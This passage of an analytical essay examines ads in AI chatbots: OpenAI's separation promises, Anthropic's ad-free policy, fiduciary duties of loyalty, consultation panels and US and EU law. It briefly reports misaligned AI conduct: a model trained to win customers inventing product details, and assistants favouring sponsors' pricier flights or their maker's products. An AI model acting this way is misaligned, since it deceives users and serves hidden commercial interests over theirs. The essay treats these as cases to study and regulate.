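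Awan says OpenAI ranks user trust first, then value to the user, then value to the advertiser, and revenue last. He gives the example of someone who buys a product they like from an ad, then wonders whether ChatGPT was listening through the microphone. The ad was useful to that person, but OpenAI would count it as a failure because it reduced their trust.

The podcast's host asked what would protect the answers in ten years, when a whole division might depend on ad revenue. Awan replied that OpenAI is "in the business of trust". The company wants people to share their most important information with a personal assistant, and later with devices, so letting advertisers influence the answers would risk a business much larger than advertising. Because this argument relies on OpenAI's self-interest, it may hold for longer than one that relies on its good intentions.

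### What separation leaves open

The self-interest argument works best against betrayals that users would discover. Fewer than a quarter of people in the e-book experiment's main persuasion group noticed any bias, so a company could steer many users without losing their trust. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that users can't check for subtle changes to answers without access to the model's training.

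Ad income can also shape an assistant that has no information about ads. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT. One answers a question about mattresses in a single reply, while the other asks follow-up questions and takes four replies, which gives it four places for an ad. If OpenAI chose the second version because it earned more, ads would have changed the answers even though the model never saw one. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT rules this out. That promise matters as much as answer independence, but it is harder to check because a company can have good reasons to choose a version that asks follow-up questions.

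Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing ads, expects the company to weaken its rules. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she writes that ads aren't immoral and that the first ones will probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worries that growing ad income will give the company strong reasons to override those principles. Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes. She also cites reports that OpenAI already optimised ChatGPT for daily active users, which suggests that ads would add to an existing pressure.

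OpenAI has sometimes put the product before ads. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that Altman postponed advertising in December 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. But Heath attributes that decision to competition from Google and Anthropic, so it is better evidence that competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions than that OpenAI will act out of loyalty to users.

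That same month, The Information reported on internal mock-ups that suggested giving sponsored content priority in ChatGPT's answers, according to *How do ChatGPT ads work?*. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans, and the principles it published in January forbid such a design.

Simo also told Heath that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever". But with total revenue of about $50 billion a year, ads could bring in nearly $25 billion and still be a minority. That is about eight times as much as they earned at the rate OpenAI gave after Cyber Monday.

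### Anthropic's case for an ad-free assistant

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom. An assistant with ads would also consider whether the conversation offered a chance to sell something. The two aims will often lead to the same advice, but the user shouldn't have to work out when they don't.

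Anthropic also objects to ads that appear separately from the chatbot's answers. It wants Claude to be "a clear space to think and work", and it found that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude were sensitive or deeply personal. Ads would also reward the company for keeping people in the chat and bringing them back, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Search engine users expect to have to distinguish real results from sponsored ones, but Anthropic thinks people confiding in an assistant shouldn't have to.

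Anthropic also argues that an incentive to sell could have effects nobody intended, because developers can't yet predict exactly how the goals they set in training will shape a model's behaviour. In El and Zou's experiment, a model trained to win over customers began to invent product details, which gives this worry some support.

Anthropic argues that ad incentives "tend to expand over time" once a company has revenue targets to meet, so it would rather not put ads in its chatbot. It doesn't oppose advertising in general. It runs ads for its own products, accepts that other AI companies might reasonably decide differently, and concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of the problems.

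A ban on ads is also easier for users to check than a promise that ads won't influence answers. Anyone who sees a sponsored link beside a conversation with Claude knows that Anthropic has broken its promise, but detecting a small influence of ads on ChatGPT's recommendations could take tens of thousands of answers. This advantage applies only to visible ads, since users would find it just as hard to detect if Anthropic secretly took money to recommend a mattress.

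### Who pays when there are no ads?

Claude has a free plan, which Altman left out when he described it as a product for rich people. Anthropic says it keeps improving the smaller models behind that plan, gives nonprofits a large discount and may offer cheaper subscriptions where there is demand. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions.

His point about scale is stronger. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that in late 2025 about 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a Plus or Pro subscription, leaving about 765 million without one. By December 2026 about 1.1 billion people were using it without paying. A company with far fewer free users can support them more easily, so Anthropic's decision to go without ads doesn't prove that OpenAI could do the same.

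Hitzig argues that AI companies don't have to choose between running ads and excluding people who can't pay. One of her alternatives is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work they once paid people to do, to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American phone companies already pay into a similar fund that keeps service affordable for poorer and rural households.

The sums aren't impossible. If ads bring in $3 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion, a surcharge of a little over 6% on all its other income would replace them, provided no customers left. Charging only businesses would require a higher rate. Some customers would probably leave if only OpenAI charged extra, which is why the phone companies' contributions are compulsory.

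Subscriptions create conflicts of interest too. A company that relies on them has a reason to push people to upgrade and to make subscribers feel they can't manage without the assistant. The assistant may also favour the company's own products, as Claude did in the tests of coding assistants. Anthropic's statement that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong.

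The promise also covers only Anthropic's own assistant. A travel website can pay to use the same model and tell it to favour sponsors, as in the flight test, where Claude sometimes recommended the sponsor's more expensive flight. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases for users, and its promise doesn't mention commissions. If Anthropic earned more from some shops than others, it would have much the same conflict of interest as a company that sells ads.

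Anthropic can also change its policy. It says only that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit it. OpenAI describes the independence of ChatGPT's answers as something that "will always remain true", but this too is a voluntary commitment. A legal duty would give users a claim against a company that broke its promise.

### The argument for a duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, trustee or investment adviser, must act in another person's interest because that person depends on their judgment. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which seemed to work for the user but could quietly favour the company that made them. They argued that an AI could be more loyal than a lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

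Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains how such a duty could arise between a chatbot's developer and its users:

1. The developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, such as how the assistant responds, what it remembers and when it steps in.
2. Users can't protect themselves from bad decisions about these things, because they can't see the training or check whose interests it serves.
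3. Over weeks and months, users share more about themselves and come to rely on the assistant.
4. The developer has invited this reliance by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user.

The fourth step is crucial. Employers also have power over things that matter to their employees, but they aren't fiduciaries, because they haven't undertaken to act in the employees' interest. A chatbot company makes that undertaking through the chatbot's design, and Lange argues that small print can't cancel it. The company then owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, which means telling them what they need to know to protect themselves.

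Erickson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more directly in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, arguing that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. Critics might object that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't build a relationship with its user or give advice on every part of their life, and that the duty would in any case fall on the company.

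If Lange is right, the duty depends on how someone uses the assistant. A person who has told ChatGPT about their health, marriage and money for a year has a much stronger claim to it than someone who asks for one recipe without logging in. The long-term user is also the one a personalised ad system has the most information about.

Hitzig describes the chats people had before ChatGPT carried ads as an archive of candour, built up partly because users believed the chatbot had no hidden motive. OpenAI showed some openness by announcing its plans for ads 24 days before it began testing them. It could have gone further by choosing ads based only on chats that took place after the announcement, unless a user agreed to the use of earlier ones.

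### Why a conflict can be a breach without harm

Suppose a trustee invests a family's money in a company that she partly owns, and the family makes a profit. Lange explains that the trustee has still breached her duty of loyalty, because she based her decision partly on her own interest.

This may seem harsh, but the family can't see which other investments she would have considered if she had owned no shares. If they had to prove a loss before objecting, she could nearly always claim to have acted in good faith. The duty protects them from having to depend on judgment they can't check. A ChatGPT user who gets a mattress recommendation is in a similar position, since the sponsor's mattress might really be the best one.

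A duty of loyalty wouldn't stop companies from making money. Lange distinguishes between kinds of feedback a developer might use to improve an assistant. Evidence that an answer helped the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead and leaves the problem alone to protect engagement. Measures of retention or income create a real conflict because they bring the company's own interest into its decisions about the assistant.

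By that standard, giving up ads isn't enough to make an assistant loyal. Aguirre and colleagues proposed tying a company's income to whether people use an assistant rather than to what it does, for example through a subscription or the price of a phone. That removes the financial reason to recommend one mattress over another. But subscriptions depend on retention, so if Anthropic trained Claude to make people renew, it would face the conflict Lange describes.

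### What a loyal company would do about ads

Lange writes that fiduciary law requires a company to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that the company's interest doesn't affect its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity that causes the conflict. Erickson would have the assistant disclose a conflict, avoid it or decline to answer. The table applies these responses, along with consent, to the case of a user who asks about loans.

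| Response | What it could mean for a question about loans | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A line above the answer states that lenders advertise on the service | The conflict remains, and users may ignore the line |
| Consent | The user agrees to see loan ads in return for more messages | People short of money may feel that they have little choice |
| Neutralising | The people and data behind the answers are separate from the ad business | Users can't check the separation |
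| Removal | The company accepts no ads from lenders, or no ads at all | Less income to pay for free use |
| Refusal | The assistant declines to recommend a lender | The user still needs help |

OpenAI's separation is meant to neutralise the conflict rather than remove it. The model may have no information about the ads, but the company that trains it does, and the company owes the duty of loyalty. Besides separate software, Lange would require separate teams for engagement and for design decisions that affect users, independent reviews of training, records of why the company made each decision, and people who are accountable for the results.

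Lange thinks neutralising a conflict of interest is harder for chatbots than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, whereas engagement is often part of what a company trains its assistant to achieve. Ad income is easier to separate from the assistant's advice than engagement is. If OpenAI kept clicks, purchases and time spent out of ChatGPT's training and product decisions, its ad income would be more like the adviser's commission. Ads separated in this way could meet Lange's standard, but only if outsiders could confirm the separation.

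Disclosure alone is unlikely to be enough. Aguirre and colleagues predict that companies will bury disclosures in their terms of use or, if the law prevents this, repeat them so often that people stop reading them, as with cookie notices. Lange adds that people who read a warning when they sign up may forget it or assume it doesn't apply to their current conversation. Erickson is more hopeful and argues that an assistant open about its conflicts of interest might earn more trust in the long run.

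Refusing to answer protects the user from biased advice but may leave them without any advice. An assistant whose ads are kept separate from its answers should usually reject the lender's ad and answer the question.

### Can users agree to a conflict?

A client can release a fiduciary from part of the duty of loyalty. A lawyer, for example, may act despite some conflicts of interest if the client understands them and agrees. Users could plausibly consent to a labelled ad in a box in the same way, because they can see what they are accepting. ChatGPT's Free users can also refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages, though Go subscribers can't.

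Consent is much weaker when ads are part of the answer, because people who don't notice that an answer favours a sponsor can't accept or reject this at the time. They could still agree in advance to an assistant that sometimes favours sponsors, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. But a trial has independent monitors who can stop it if it is harming patients. A company that asked for this kind of consent would need similar supervision and would have to ask again before using people's conversations in a new way.

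### Lessons from doctors and newspapers

Doctors' duty to their patients may not prevent small gifts from influencing them. In a 2016 study of nearly 280,000 American doctors, Colette DeJong and colleagues found that those who had accepted even one meal promoting a brand-name drug prescribed it more often than others did. The meals cost less than $20 on average. Some doctors may have accepted meals from companies whose drugs they already preferred, so the study doesn't prove that the meals changed their decisions.

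Newspapers are a closer comparison, because many depend on ads and try to keep advertisers from influencing their coverage. In 2006 the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz reported that three American personal finance publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them. They found no such link at two national newspapers. These findings support both OpenAI's view that ads can be kept separate from answers and its critics' view that a company's assurance of this isn't enough.

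Reuter and Zitzewitz also estimated that readers lost little, because the favoured funds did about as well as those the publications would otherwise have recommended. Under a duty of loyalty, the publications would still have failed their readers, though someone who cares only about harm might see no serious problem.

The economists could do this research because everyone who buys a magazine gets the same recommendations. A chatbot gives each person a private answer that may never appear again, so outsiders would have much more trouble discovering the same bias.

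### Objections to the duty

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data. In Lange's summary, they argued that the conflict of interest is built into such companies' business, that courts would struggle to enforce the duty for so many users, and that calling a company a fiduciary could take the place of stronger rules. The first objection is especially serious for a company funded by ads, whose directors also have obligations to shareholders. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

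Some economists and lawyers see fiduciary duties as standard contract terms that fill in what the two sides would have agreed to if they had discussed it. Free users might well have agreed to labelled ads in exchange for a better assistant, in which case showing them such ads wouldn't be disloyal. Lange doesn't try to settle this dispute, but it matters for ads because it determines whether a bargain most users would accept can make a conflict of interest acceptable.

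A user's best interest is also hard to define. Aguirre and colleagues ask what should happen when a person's interests conflict with each other or with someone else's. An assistant that took its duty of loyalty too seriously could annoy users, for example by refusing to recommend a vape to an adult who asked for one. Erickson would have the assistant warn people about most risks and refuse only in extreme cases, depending on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects others. A narrower duty to keep the company's income from influencing the advice would avoid much of this difficulty.

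*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for chatbot companies to owe a duty of care, citing claims that a chatbot contributed to teenagers' suicides. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, so a company whose chatbot gives a biased but harmless mattress recommendation might meet that duty but breach a duty of loyalty.

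### Disagreements about facts and values

Evidence could settle part of the dispute. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether ad income will eventually influence the assistant and how much worse free plans would be without ads. Repeated outside audits would help answer the first question. To help answer the second, OpenAI could publish what it spends on free users and how far ads have raised those users' usage limits.

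Suppose ten years of audits found that ads had never affected ChatGPT's answers or made its conversations longer. Lange would have little reason to object, because OpenAI would have neutralised the conflict of interest. Anthropic could still hold that an ad doesn't belong beside a conversation about someone's marriage, because the audits wouldn't change its judgment about what kind of setting an assistant should provide.

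Suppose the audits found a slight bias that cost the average user $1 a year, while ads paid for improvements worth $20 a year to the same user. Someone who judged the arrangement by its results would probably keep the ads, at least if no group of users lost much more than the average. Someone who thought of the company as a trustee would object that it had no right to make that trade without asking users.

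## Who should set the rules, and by what process?

OpenAI writes most of the rules for ads in ChatGPT itself. In April, it ended its default block on ads near medical, legal and financial advice, and it didn't need anyone's permission to do so. US and EU laws prohibit many kinds of hidden advertising but mostly let the company decide where a labelled ad may appear. There are established ways to give other people a say in such decisions, but no chatbot company appears to have published results from using one to decide on ads.

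### Who has a stake

| Party | Could gain | Could lose | Influence today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | Better answers and more messages without paying | Money, privacy and unbiased advice | Can turn off ads, complain or leave |
| Subscribers | A service with more money to improve | Higher prices for ad-free plans | Can cancel |
| Advertisers | Customers who are ready to choose | Money spent on clicks that don't sell | Can stop buying ads |
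| Operators | Income and more users | Trust, and money if people sue | Write the rules |
| Publishers | Payment for articles the chatbot uses | Readers who get the answer without visiting their sites | Can negotiate, sue or try to block the chatbot |
| People affected by bad advice | Very little | Health, money or safety | Almost none |

The last group includes people who never use the chatbot, such as the dinner guest with a nut allergy or the children of someone who takes out a ruinous loan. They can't threaten to leave, so an operator that listens only to its customers won't hear from them.

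Publishers' interests depend on how the chatbot's operator pays them. In 2024 Perplexity offered news sites a share of the income from ads shown beside answers that used their articles. A newspaper with a deal like that earns more when the chatbot shows more ads, which could discourage it from reporting critically on them.

### Ways to give people a say

Value sensitive design makes people's values part of the engineering work from the start. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, describe three activities that a team repeats as it learns more. For chatbot ads, they could work like this:

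1. In the conceptual stage, the team lists who the ads affect, what those people care about and where their interests conflict.
2. In the empirical stage, it runs surveys, interviews and experiments to find out how people really respond.
3. In the technical stage, it tests whether the design protects what people value, for example by measuring how often a filter misses a sensitive conversation.

One technique from this tradition, "value dams and flows", gives small groups some protection. A dam rules out any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose, while a flow favours options that many people like. If 5% of users find loan ads intolerable and the other 95% don't mind them, a dam could block the ads even though they would be acceptable on average.

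In an impact assessment, a company describes its product before launch, lists who it could harm, estimates how likely and serious each harm is, and changes the design to reduce them. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies often assess themselves, which is an obvious weakness. California has tried to fix this for children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a law signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. His report doesn't mention ads, though an assessor could reasonably count a loan ad shown to a fifteen-year-old as a risk.

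A user panel is a group of customers whom the company consults repeatedly. In a citizens' jury, which is more demanding, members of the public chosen by lottery hear evidence from experts with opposing views, question them, deliberate for several days and publish recommendations. Unlike a panel of current users, a jury can include people who stopped using the chatbot because of its ads.

A lottery can still leave out the people with most at stake. If 2% of the public are in serious debt, a jury of 24 has about a 62% chance of including none of them, so the organisers would need to reserve seats for them. The mix of members also affects how a jury judges risk. Dinan and colleagues cite surveys in which white men rated similar risks lower than women and non-white men did.

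AI companies have tried this kind of consultation on questions other than advertising. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave, and Anthropic used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a version of Claude.

Independent review boards differ in how much power they have. American universities need approval from such a board before they run most federally funded research on people, and the board can refuse or stop a study. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts but can only advise it on policy. A board for chatbot ads would need access to the operator's data and the power to delay a launch. Otherwise, it could do little more than comment afterwards.

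### The 2021 framework

Dinan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, wrote their framework for researchers deciding whether to release a conversational model. They apply it to two hypothetical cases. In one, researchers let others download a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its replies), and in the other, they put a small demonstration online. The framework doesn't cover ads, but its eight parts can be adapted to them fairly easily.

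| Part | What an operator could ask about ads |
|---|---|
| Intended use | What are the ads for, and how else might advertisers use them? |
| Audience | Who will see them, including teenagers with false ages? |
| Envisioned impact | Whom could they help or harm? |
| Impact investigation | Do tests confirm those benefits and harms? |
| Wider viewpoints | What do debt advisers, doctors and affected users think? |
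| Policies | Which ads, topics and users should be off limits? |
| Transparency | What do users need to know before they rely on an answer? |
| Feedback | How can people report harm, and what will change if they do? |

The framework doesn't determine what to do when values conflict. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Someone who wants the greatest total benefit might release it, while someone who puts individual rights first might not. Working through the framework's eight parts would clarify the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide whether to release the chatbot.

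The framework also recommends treating the first decision as provisional, because uses and values change. OpenAI partly followed this advice by launching to adults in one country and checking its trust metrics before expanding. But OpenAI chose the metrics, judged the results and decided to go ahead, so the launch lacked the wider viewpoints that the framework recommends.

### A panel on debt

Suppose an operator asks a panel of 24 people whether ads may appear after questions about debt. Twelve are users chosen by lottery, eight have been in serious debt, and four have suffered because of a relative's borrowing. Lenders, debt advisers and the operator's staff give evidence but don't vote. The panel considers four options for someone who asks what to do about a missed credit card payment.

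| Option | What the user might see | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Any approved ad | A personal loan | Lenders may bid most for the people in most trouble |
| No ads from financial companies | A bottle of hot sauce | Users may still hold back details because ads are present |
| Only an unpaid link to free debt advice | A charity's helpline | Someone has to choose the charity |
| No ads | Only the answer | The operator loses some income |

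OpenAI's present rules are closest to the first option, with exceptions for debt settlement, credit repair and signs of serious financial hardship.

The panel would need to know how many people ask about debt and how many of them are already behind on payments. It would also need to know what happened to people who clicked on a loan ad, compared with similar people who saw none. Advertisers' sales figures wouldn't be enough, because they count every loan as a sale, even one that ruins the borrower.

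To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users ask 10 million questions about debt a month and 3% of the answers carry a loan ad. If one in 200 viewers clicks, the ads get 1,500 clicks. At $22 each, the highest price advertisers reported in September, the operator earns $33,000. One in ten of those who click, or 150 people, takes out a loan. Of these, 100 save $150 each by replacing a more expensive debt, and 50 lose $900 each on a loan they can't repay.

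Together, the borrowers are $30,000 worse off. A panel that only compared this with the operator's income of $33,000 a month would allow the ads, because the operator gains $3,000 more than the borrowers lose. But the people who lose are already in debt, while the operator's gain is less than a thousandth of one percent of OpenAI's revenue. Most of the borrowers gain, which is a real argument for the ads, but the assistant could tell them about cheaper loans without taking a lender's money.

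The operator should be able to veto any option that makes it carry an ad it doesn't want. The eight members who have been in debt could have a value dam, meaning the panel drops any option that three of them strongly oppose. Lenders would have no veto. If the panel can't agree, the answer should carry no ads, since otherwise a lender's allies could win by prolonging the argument. With these numbers, the first option would probably fail, and the panel would choose among the other three.

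The panel would also have to decide whether companies may use sensitive conversations to choose later ads. Senator Markey (2026) asked OpenAI in a January letter whether it would do so. If it did, a loan ad could appear below a recipe days later, much like the divorce lawyer's ad, and a ban that covered only the original conversation wouldn't prevent it.

The operator could ignore the panel's decision unless it had agreed in advance to follow it. It could at least promise to publish its reasons for any decision it rejects.

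### US law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

In a 2015 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that an ad can be deceptive because of its format, even if every claim in it is true. It advises companies to put disclosures close to the ad, in plain language and where people will notice them. This guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. An unlabelled ad in a chatbot's answer is therefore probably illegal already, while one in a clearly labelled box below the answer probably isn't. The law is less clear about an answer that dwells on treadmills because a manufacturer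 paid, since nobody has tested such a case.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a more specific rule. It has to obtain an order first, then seek a penalty if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

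The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies doesn't seem to be about ads. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. By 26 October the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The documents on marketing and privacy could show what OpenAI has told users about ads, but neither of Curi's reports mentions chatbot ads as a subject of the inquiry.

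An earlier FTC study came closer. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, but the reported claims concern whether it misled people about ChatGPT's safety.

### Markey's letters and two bills

On 22 January, six days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads, Senator Markey wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He acknowledged that OpenAI had promised important safeguards, including labels and a ban on ads for under-18s, but he asked how it would recognise sensitive conversations and whether advertisers could pay to influence ChatGPT's training. He requested answers by 12 February. A senator's letter can draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't oblige a company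 to reply or wait, and OpenAI began testing ads three days before his deadline.

In March he introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. As introduced, the bill would stop companies from using a chatbot to advertise to anyone they know is under 18. It would also ban recommendations to minors when a financial connection with the seller materially affects the recommendation, so it covers ads hidden in answers as well as ads shown separately.

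"Know" includes what a company should have realised from the circumstances, but the bill doesn't require companies to check ages. A fifteen-year-old who gives a false age might be protected if he asks about his school homework every evening, but might not be if he asks only about headphones.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* says that the committee approved an amended version of the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from a privacy group that supports the bill, reports that the amendments removed the right of private individuals to sue. Parents would therefore have to rely on public officials to take companies to court.

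Representative Seth Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would protect adults too. It would cover chatbots with more than 50,000 monthly users and require disclosure when a commercial deal influences an answer. Such influence includes paid mentions, rankings and omissions, affiliate links, and training data funded by a third party under such a deal. The disclosure would have to appear before or with the relevant text and be visible without scrolling. Users would also have to be able to ask whether a deal had influenced any answer in the conversation.

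Representative Magaziner's bill would expose, for example, advice that steers someone towards a sponsored loan, according to his office's announcement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). The announcement also cites a study in which most models favoured sponsors' flights. Under the bill, a person harmed by a hidden deal could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could award more if the company acted knowingly.

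The bill has two gaps. It defines a commercial arrangement as one that influences the content of an answer, so it probably wouldn't apply to ChatGPT's ad boxes if they don't affect that content. And the register of deals that operators would have to keep is internal, so outsiders couldn't use it to look for undisclosed influence.

Both bills would treat a violation like a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek fines for a first offence. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

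States have moved faster. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. A Utah law already requires companies to label ads in mental health chatbots and prohibits them from choosing ads for other products based on what someone tells the chatbot. ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads this way in ordinary conversations, but the Utah law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy. New York's law on companion chatbots, which takes effect on 1 January, lets the state seek damages or a shutdown if a chatbot breaks the law's rules for minors.

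### EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers if this is likely to affect a purchase. It always prohibits showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a place or a higher ranking. A travel chatbot that secretly put a sponsor's flight first would probably break this rule. The directive also takes account of groups who are especially vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity. National authorities enforce it, so the same ad could get a quicker response in one country than in another.

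The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads, identify who paid for them and explain the main reasons a user is seeing them. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which doesn't fit a private chat well. The Act sets separate duties for very large search engines, including keeping a public archive of their ads. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million. But these duties begin only after the European Commission designates a service, and at the start of 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

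An ad archive would help researchers see which lenders advertise and whom they try to reach, but it wouldn't show whether an ad had influenced a chatbot's answer.

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation with similar results. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

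The ban applies only to significant harm, which limits what it can do about ads. A chatbot that secretly steered people towards a sponsor's e-book probably wouldn't meet that requirement, although the directive on unfair practices could still apply. A chatbot that detected desperation and pushed a ruinous loan might meet it. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of an AI system that targets people in desperate financial situations with ads for predatory financial products. Under the Act, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

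The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for further rules, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of the year. The act would cover manipulative design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree to it.

### Promises, codes and laws

| | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
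| Company promise | The company, at any time | The company; regulators if the promise misleads people | OpenAI's answer independence |
| Industry code | The industry body and its members | The industry body, usually through publicity or referral to a regulator | Britain's advertising code |
| Binding law | Legislators, or regulators with powers they delegate | Regulators and courts, and sometimes individuals | The EU's AI Act |

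A company's promise can therefore have some legal force. If OpenAI let advertisers influence answers while telling users that it didn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. But the promise doesn't guarantee that the policy will last. OpenAI could avoid a deception claim by announcing a change first, just as it revised its rules on sensitive topics.

Industry codes are harder for one company to rewrite, but the companies that fund them may resist strict rules. Britain's code requires ads to be obviously identifiable. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the code and can publicly criticise offenders, but it can't fine them. The industry's work on chatbot ads is at an earlier stage. The NAI, an American association of advertising technology companies, has published Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, which offers considerations for using these ads responsibly but nothing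 that users can enforce.

Laws change slowly, which protects people when a company changes its mind but can also leave a bad rule in place for years. A law could set the few limits that shouldn't depend on revenue, such as the ban on hidden ads, and require operators to consult affected people about the rest. A panel could then revise its rule on debt questions within months if new evidence showed that the rule was blocking useful offers or letting harmful ones through.
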